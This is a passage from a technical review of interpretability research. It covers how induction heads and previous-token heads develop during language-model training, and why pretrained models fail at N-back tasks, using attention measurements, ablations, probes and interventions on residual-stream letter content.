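averaged over ten random orders. If the list contains "G R D B" and the current token is "R", then the earlier "R" is at lag 0, "D" at lag +1 and "G" at lag −1. The published curves rise above 1 and fall below 0, so they must show scores before the softmax instead of attention weights.

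The induction matching score does use the weights. It is the share of a head's attention that falls on tokens that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one:

$$I = \frac{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}\,m_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} a_{ij}},$$

where $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the token at position $i$ is the same as the token just before position $j$, and 0 otherwise.

Uniform attention over the 1,000 tokens would give a score of about 0.0007, the value the researchers measured before training. A perfect induction head would reach only about 0.5, because the first copy has nothing to match but still counts in the denominator. A head that scores 0.05 therefore gives the right token about 10 per cent of its attention in the second copy.

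Mistry and colleagues classified a head as an induction head if its lag curve between −10 and +10 peaked at +1. The table shows how many of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small met this criterion, and their average matching score. The last row is iteration 4,000 for WikiText and 10,000 for the two samples of FineWeb, a collection of web pages.

| Iteration | WikiText, 117 million tokens | FineWeb, 1 billion tokens | FineWeb, 10 billion tokens |
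|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0007 (4 heads) | 0.0007 (4 heads) | 0.0007 (4 heads) |
| 500 | 0.0006 (3 heads) | 0.0002 (3 heads) | 0.0003 (4 heads) |
| 1,000 | 0.0012 (19 heads) | 0.008 (25 heads) | 0.03 (24 heads) |
| Last | 0.0024 (20 heads) | 0.016 (25 heads) | 0.05 (39 heads) |

The few heads at the start are no more than chance would produce. A random curve is equally likely to peak at any of the 21 lags, so about seven of the 144 heads would peak at any given lag.

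Mistry and colleagues describe the growth as gradual, and the average score did rise slowly on WikiText. On the larger FineWeb sample, however, it increased a hundredfold between iterations 500 and 1,000. The average covers only the heads that meet the criterion at a given iteration, so it can change because different heads qualify.

Recency took longer to develop. On WikiText, the slope of the lag curve away from the repeated token was 0 at the start, 0.0015 at iteration 1,000 and about 0.003 from iteration 3,000 on. The contiguity effect was one-sided, whereas in people it extends in both directions. Scores were highest just after the earlier occurrence and fell off over about three tokens, with no similar gradual decline on the other side.

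Better induction attention didn't necessarily improve language modeling. When Mistry and colleagues varied the strength of the position vectors on WikiText, the average matching score ranged from 0.0006 to 0.0055, but the models' perplexity, a measure of how badly they predict text, stayed between 19.7 and 19.8.

### What happens without the induction heads

To test whether the heads affected the output, Mistry and colleagues gave the trained models 500 random tokens followed by a repeat of one from the middle. After about 1,000 training iterations, the models had become roughly ten times as likely to continue with the token that had followed the repeated one in the list. Removing the heads with a matching score above 0.01, about 5 per cent of all heads, eliminated this tendency. Removing the same number of other heads from the same layers had a much smaller effect, particularly in the FineWeb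 models.

Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, repeated the test on public models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Removing the 100 strongest induction heads substantially weakened the preference in most models that had it. In the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model, the next token's probability fell from 0.0042 with one head removed to 0.0002 with 100 removed. Llama 3.1 showed little preference to begin with.

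Removing random heads instead usually increased the preference, so some heads apparently suppress repetition. In the patching test, a patch could therefore raise the right token's probability by weakening one of these heads. A head that becomes a sink might have this effect, which is another reason to treat sinks separately.

### Regular averages, sudden answers

Averaging over prompts can hide sudden changes. If ten prompts go from wrong to right at ten different times, average accuracy rises in ten small steps. In language models, the averages look much more regular than the individual prompts. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, tracked previous-token attention in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds each. In every run, the strongest previous-token head developed at around step 1,000, somewhat earlier in larger models. Its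 position in the network varied much more.

Previous-token attention is part of copying, yet runs first solved the copying prompt at widely different times. Slow progress towards a threshold could produce this scatter, but not sudden late jumps in probability, which must have another cause. Suppose the correct token's lead over the most likely wrong token grows as the natural logarithm of training time. A run that needs an extra lead of 0.7 would then take twice as long to answer correctly, but the lead would grow by less than 0.02 between steps 60,000 and 61,000, far too little for a sudden jump.

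Baherwani and colleagues suggest that a model may learn how to copy at one time and when to copy at another. They compared the top 16 heads for different copying prompts in the 410-million-parameter models. Two prompts shared about six of these heads on average, compared with one or two expected by chance. This partial overlap is consistent with a shared copying mechanism and separate parts that activate it, though noise in the ranking would also reduce the overlap. The comparison includes only the seven of ten runs that solved every copying prompt, so success on the original prompt didn't guarantee success on similar ones.

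The same contrast appears in ordinary tests. Van der Wal and colleagues found that Pythia models of the same size but with different seeds usually reached similar accuracy on multiple-choice questions, but their individual answers agreed only moderately, with a kappa of about 0.5 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement).

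## Pretrained language models on N-back: attention on the target, wrong answer

Pretrained language models get worse at N-back as N grows, although two transformer layers are enough to solve the task. This may be because their attention isn't concentrated enough on the target. Gong tested this explanation in 15 language models. When a model missed a match, its most important attention heads had usually attended to the target. The evidence is less clear for lures and for the largest model.

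### Two explanations for the same errors

In the 2-back sequence "r k t r", the answer at the last letter is "no match", because the target is "k" and the "r" three steps back is a lure. On the precision account, a head can't separate neighbouring positions sharply enough, so some of the attention that should go to the "k" goes to the "r", and the model reads the wrong letter. This is Gong and Zhang's explanation for small transformers, and Veličković and colleagues' proof of softmax dispersion gives it some theoretical support.

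According to the interference account, attention finds the "k", but the model's internal vectors mix it with other recent letters, which corrupts the decision. Xiong and colleagues found evidence for this account in a range of pretrained models. The models' errors were biased towards recent items, and their internal representations of different items overlapped. Correct recall depended on suppressing the irrelevant items, and performance improved when the researchers suppressed information about the items' content.

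Both accounts predict errors on lures. The precision account predicts that attention is off the target when the model makes a mistake, and that sharpening it should reduce errors. The interference account predicts that attention is on the target even when the model answers wrongly, and that removing the other letters should reduce errors more than sharpening attention would.

### How the models performed

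Gong tested seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and four Qwen2.5 models, with 70 million to 14 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a one-sentence instruction, three solved sequences and a test sequence, with one letter and its answer per line. The earlier answers in the test sequence were always correct, so a model's mistakes could not affect its later answers.

The median d' fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. Larger models did better mainly on the easy versions. Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model, had a d' of 4.28 at N = 1 but only 1.15 at N = 6.

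Most false alarms were on lures. At N = 2, the models answered "match" to a median of 79 per cent of lures one step from the target, almost as often as they did to true matches (about 85 per cent). For other non-matches, the figure was 4 per cent.

### Attention on missed matches

To find the heads that matter, Gong ran each model on pairs of sequences that differed only in the target letter, so that the correct answer changed. Gong then copied one head's output from the first run into the second and measured how much of the first answer this restored. At N = 2, the best single head restored between 16 and 73 per cent of the difference, depending on the model.

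Gong then measured how much attention the top five heads gave to the target's line and to the lines just before and after it. Attention counts as off the target if either neighbouring line gets more. The table gives medians across models.

| Type of trial | Attention off the target |
|---|---|
| Match, answered correctly | 9–12% |
| Match, missed | 16% at N = 2, 7% at N = 3, 8% at N = 4 |
| Non-match, answered correctly | about 75% |
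| Lure, answered "match" | 91–96% |

Attention was on the target about as often for missed matches as for correctly identified ones, so misplaced attention can't explain most misses. A classifier trained on the attention heads' outputs helped locate the error. In 41 to 57 per cent of misses, attention was on the target but the heads' outputs already indicated the wrong answer. In another 27 to 43 per cent, the outputs indicated the right answer, but later layers lost it.

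The test compares only three lines, so a head passes if it gives the target's line 5 per cent of its attention and each neighbour 3 per cent, even though the other 89 per cent goes elsewhere. Also, on a match, a head that attends to any repeat of the current letter, whatever its distance, would attend to the target too. Missed matches are therefore weak evidence about whether the heads can tell neighbouring distances apart.

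### Attention on lure errors

Lures do test this, and on lure trials attention was nearly always on a neighbouring line, typically the lure's. The precision account appears to predict exactly this, but Gong replies that the heads select positions by content. They attend to wherever the current letter appeared before, which is the target's line on a match trial and the lure's line on a lure trial. The results for correct non-matches support this, since the heads favoured the target's line on only about 25 per cent of those trials, less than the one in three expected from a random choice among three lines. Gong thinks the model errs by treating the repeated letter as a match without taking its distance into account.

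This reply is only partly convincing. It shows that the precision account is wrong to assume that the heads select positions by distance and narrowly miss N. But a head that also used distance would not have attended to the lure. The position term in the small one-layer models was strong enough to keep attention off the lure, so better-directed attention might still prevent the error.

Gong gives no figure for trials on which the models correctly rejected a lure. Those trials would help show whether attention can explain why some answers were right and others wrong. It could if the heads attended to the target instead of the lure on those trials, but not if they attended to the lure just as often as when the models answered wrongly.

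### The distance is available inside the models

Gong tested whether the models encode how far back a matching letter was by training a linear probe, a simple classifier, to distinguish matches from lures using the residual stream at the current letter. The probe's performance is the probability that it scores a random match higher than a random lure, which is 0.5 at chance and 1 for perfect separation.

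The models' own preference for "match" scored a median of only 0.63 at N = 2 and 0.58 at N = 3. The probe scored 1.00 and 0.98 at the best layer. It also correctly classified 95 per cent of the models' lure false alarms as lures at N = 2, and 86 per cent at N = 3. The information it used was absent from the input vector, peaked in the middle layers and faded towards the output.

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the model's later layers can use it. The result was also weaker in the GPT-2 family, where the probe recognised only 53 to 69 per cent of lure false alarms at N = 3. *Insights into LLM Long-Context Failures* (2024) had reported a similar gap for long texts, where probes could find the position of the relevant information in models that often failed to use it in their answers.

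Language models can, however, have imprecise position information. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, studied how nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after a list of people and foods. They transferred internal vectors between prompts to separate retrieval by position in the list from retrieval by content. In one model given 20 entries, retrieval by position worked well at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20 per cent of answers in the middle, where many of the other answers came from nearby entries.

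The models compensated by also using the names and foods themselves. That can't help with a lure, because a lure has the same letter as a match would. But N-back targets are near the end of the input, where using position worked well in these lists, so the two sets of results are compatible.

### Sharpening attention and removing letters

Gong next changed the models' internal processing at N = 2, 3 and 4. This covered 43 combinations of model and N, excluding two in which the model already performed close to chance.

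To remove letter information, Gong averaged the residual stream for each of the 20 letters and found the 19 directions that distinguish these averages. For each query, Gong then halved every earlier item's component along those directions, at every layer, sparing only the target:

$$h \;\to\; h - \tfrac{1}{2}\,U U^{\top}(h - \mu).$$

Here $h$ is the vector at one position, $\mu$ is the overall average and the columns of $U$ are the 19 directions.

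| Change | Median change in d' |
|---|---|
| Sharpen the top three heads (scores divided by 0.67) | +0.05 |
| Flatten the top three heads (scores divided by 2; N = 2 and 3) | −0.32 |
| Replace the top ten heads' outputs with their averages | −0.93 |
| Do the same to ten random heads in the same layers | 0.00 |
| Halve the letter content of all earlier items except the target | +0.60 |
| Do the same with 19 random directions | −0.03 |
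| Remove the target's letter content instead (N = 2 and 3) | −1.54 |

Halving the other items' letter content helped in 42 of the 43 cases. At N = 2 and 3, it reduced the median false-alarm rate from 23 to 9 per cent, while hits barely changed. In Qwen2.5-14B, it raised d' at N = 3 from 1.60 to 3.38, which is higher than the 2.42 the model reached at N = 2 without the intervention.

A simple model of the decision explains why removing letters can help so much. Let $S$ be the gap between matches and non-matches that the target produces, and $\beta$ the change in that gap caused by other items. Lures make $\beta$ negative because they push non-matches towards "match". If $\sigma_D$ is the spread caused by other items and $\sigma_z$ the spread from all other noise, removing a fraction $\alpha$ of the other items' content gives

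$$d' = \frac{S + (1-\alpha)\beta}{\sqrt{(1-\alpha)^2\sigma_D^2 + \sigma_z^2}}.$$

With the made-up values $S = 2$, $\beta = -0.5$ and $\sigma_D = \sigma_z = 1$, removing half the unwanted content raises d' from 1.06 to 1.57, and removing all of it raises d' to 2. Sharpening a head removes only the unwanted content from that head, while many other heads keep adding their own. Under the formula, complete removal should work best, but in practice it raised d' by only 0.46, which Gong does not explain.

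Sharpening attention increases the lead of whichever position already scores highest, so when a lure scores higher than the target, sharpening moves even more weight to the lure. The small benefit from sharpening is therefore evidence that the errors don't come from attention being spread too widely, but the model could still be attending most to the wrong position.

Some of the gain from halving the letter content could also come from attention moving to the target. A lure with a weaker letter signal should attract less attention from heads that detect repeats, while the target keeps its full signal. One could rule this out by holding the attention weights at their original values and removing letters only from the information that the heads pass on, but Gong reports no such test.

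The change also requires knowing the target's position, so it isn't a practical improvement. Xiong and colleagues had removed a single direction from the models' vectors. When Gong repeated this at the positions where the models answer, the median gain was 0.11.

### Exceptions among the larger models

Some models' attention was often off the target, which the medians don't show. The table lists the three clearest exceptions, and Pythia-6.9B for comparison, at N = 2 and N = 3.

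| Model | Misses with attention off target | Change in d' without top ten heads | Change in d' with other letters halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-6.9B | 19%, 8% | −1.02, −0.34 | +0.94, +1.47 |
| GPT-2 large | 72%, 54% | −1.16, −0.89 | +0.68, +0.77 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14%, 45% | −0.27, −0.29 | +0.41, +0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 68%, 51% | −0.48, −0.17 | +0.46, +1.78 |

Gong excluded GPT-2 large from the medians because its top heads attended to none of the three lines. Those heads clearly mattered to the model's answers, so they may have read information that other heads had already copied elsewhere.

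In Qwen2.5-14B, attention was off the target on most misses, which contradicts the general claim that the models find the target and then misread it. Its top heads also mattered much less than those of the small models. Either attention really misses the target in this model, or the task is spread over so many heads that the top five are no longer representative. Gong favours the second explanation and warns that findings about individual heads may not hold for models above 14 billion parameters.

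Tests of larger models suggest that the problem isn't keeping information available. In *Strong Memory, Weak Control*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2026) found that six models with 7 to 72 billion parameters could repeat 50 digits almost perfectly but had trouble reversing 15. *Backward Digit Span Benchmarks Working Memory in LLMs* reports the same contrast in 15 frontier models.

*Unable to Forget* (2025) tested models from 0.6 billion to over 600 billion parameters and found that retrieval accuracy fell steadily with the logarithm of the amount of interference. None of these results shows whether the models attended to the wrong items or misused the right ones.

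### Were the models doing the right task?

Models may also perform poorly because they misunderstand the task, as Hu and Lewis found weaker models did. Qwen 1.5 14B still gave 1-back answers a higher probability when the 2-back instructions included a solved example, and it never got two answers in a row right in ten short practice rounds with corrections. Gemma 2 27B drifted towards 1-back answers, as GPT-3.5 had, and drifted further when the researchers put 1-back errors into its earlier answers.

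Gong's prompts prevent this drift by showing the correct earlier answers. Gong also checked the models' answers against the answers each k-back rule would give. The best-fitting k differed from N in only 14 of 90 cases, all in small models at N = 4 or more.

This check would miss a model that answers "match" whenever the current letter appeared recently. Suppose a 24-letter sequence has 8 matches, 4 lures and no other repeats. The model would get 20 letters right, and N-back would be the best-fitting rule even though the model ignores N. Its false alarms would all be on lures, much like those Gong observed. Halving the letter content of every item except the target would also improve its answers, because the target would become the only clear candidate for a repeat.

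Some models probably use more than this simple rule. Qwen2.5-14B's preference separated matches from lures with a score of 0.81 at N = 2, well above chance. The two smallest GPT-2 models, however, scored 0.49 and 0.48, so their answers showed no sign of using distance. Whether to call this interference or a failure to apply the instructions is partly a question of definition. Giving a model the same letters with different values of N would show how far the instructions affect its answers.

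The prompt seems to make a large difference. Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Replace Text in Working Memory?*, tested Qwen2.5-7B on N-back with grid positions instead of letters. Their prompts gave only brief instructions, without the extra help used in earlier studies. When they asked for 2-back or 3-back, the model's preferences still matched 1-back best. Gong gave the same model three solved sequences to learn from, and it did not show this pattern.

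### Accurate retrieval with diffuse attention

In Hu and Lewis's version of the task, the model writes down the letter from N steps back before indicating whether it matches the current one, so its output shows which letter it retrieved. When it retrieved the right letter, it almost always gave the right answer, so most errors occurred in retrieval. Writing the letter down also separates retrieval from comparison, whereas Gong's models had to complete both before producing a single answer.

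Hu and Lewis measured how much attention each head gave to the correct earlier letter during retrieval on 2-back. The last column gives the highest average for any head in any one sequence.

| Model | Correct letter, 2-back | Correct letter, 3-back | Highest attention to the correct letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 14B | 9% | 8% | 39% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 81% | 84% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14% | 17% | 5% |
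| Llama 3.1 70B | 99% | 93% | 9% |

In the better model of each family, the most focused head gave the correct letter a larger share of its attention, but this pattern did not hold across families. Llama 3.1 70B retrieved letters most accurately, although none of its heads gave the correct letter more than 9 per cent of their attention. It retrieved the right letter 57 per cent of the time on 10-back, and 72 per cent after being shown solved examples of every version from 1-back to 10-back. Qwen 1.5 14B had a head that focused far more on the correct letter, but the model nearly always retrieved the wrong one.

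Hu and Lewis could not explain the diffuse attention in the Llama models. Many heads may each contribute a little, or an earlier layer may copy the letter to a later token, from which a head then retrieves it. Hu and Lewis measure only attention to the letter itself, whereas Gong's measure also includes attention to the rest of its line.

### When the ability appears in Pythia

Pythia learned N-back as a by-product of training on ordinary text. At N = 2, d' rose from chance to nearly its final value between steps 1,000 and 8,000, within the first 6 per cent of training. The heads that matter most for the task also appeared early. Trott found that strong previous-token heads develop in Pythia at about step 1,000, when d' began to rise.

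The timing doesn't show whether attention or the use of the retrieved letter improved last. Gong reports the analyses of missed matches, the probes and the removal of letters only for fully trained models. Repeating them at the checkpoints between steps 1,000 and 8,000 could show whether heads attend to repeated letters before later layers start using the distance between them. Copying later attention maps into these checkpoints, as Baherwani and colleagues did for other prompts, would test whether better attention alone improves the answers.
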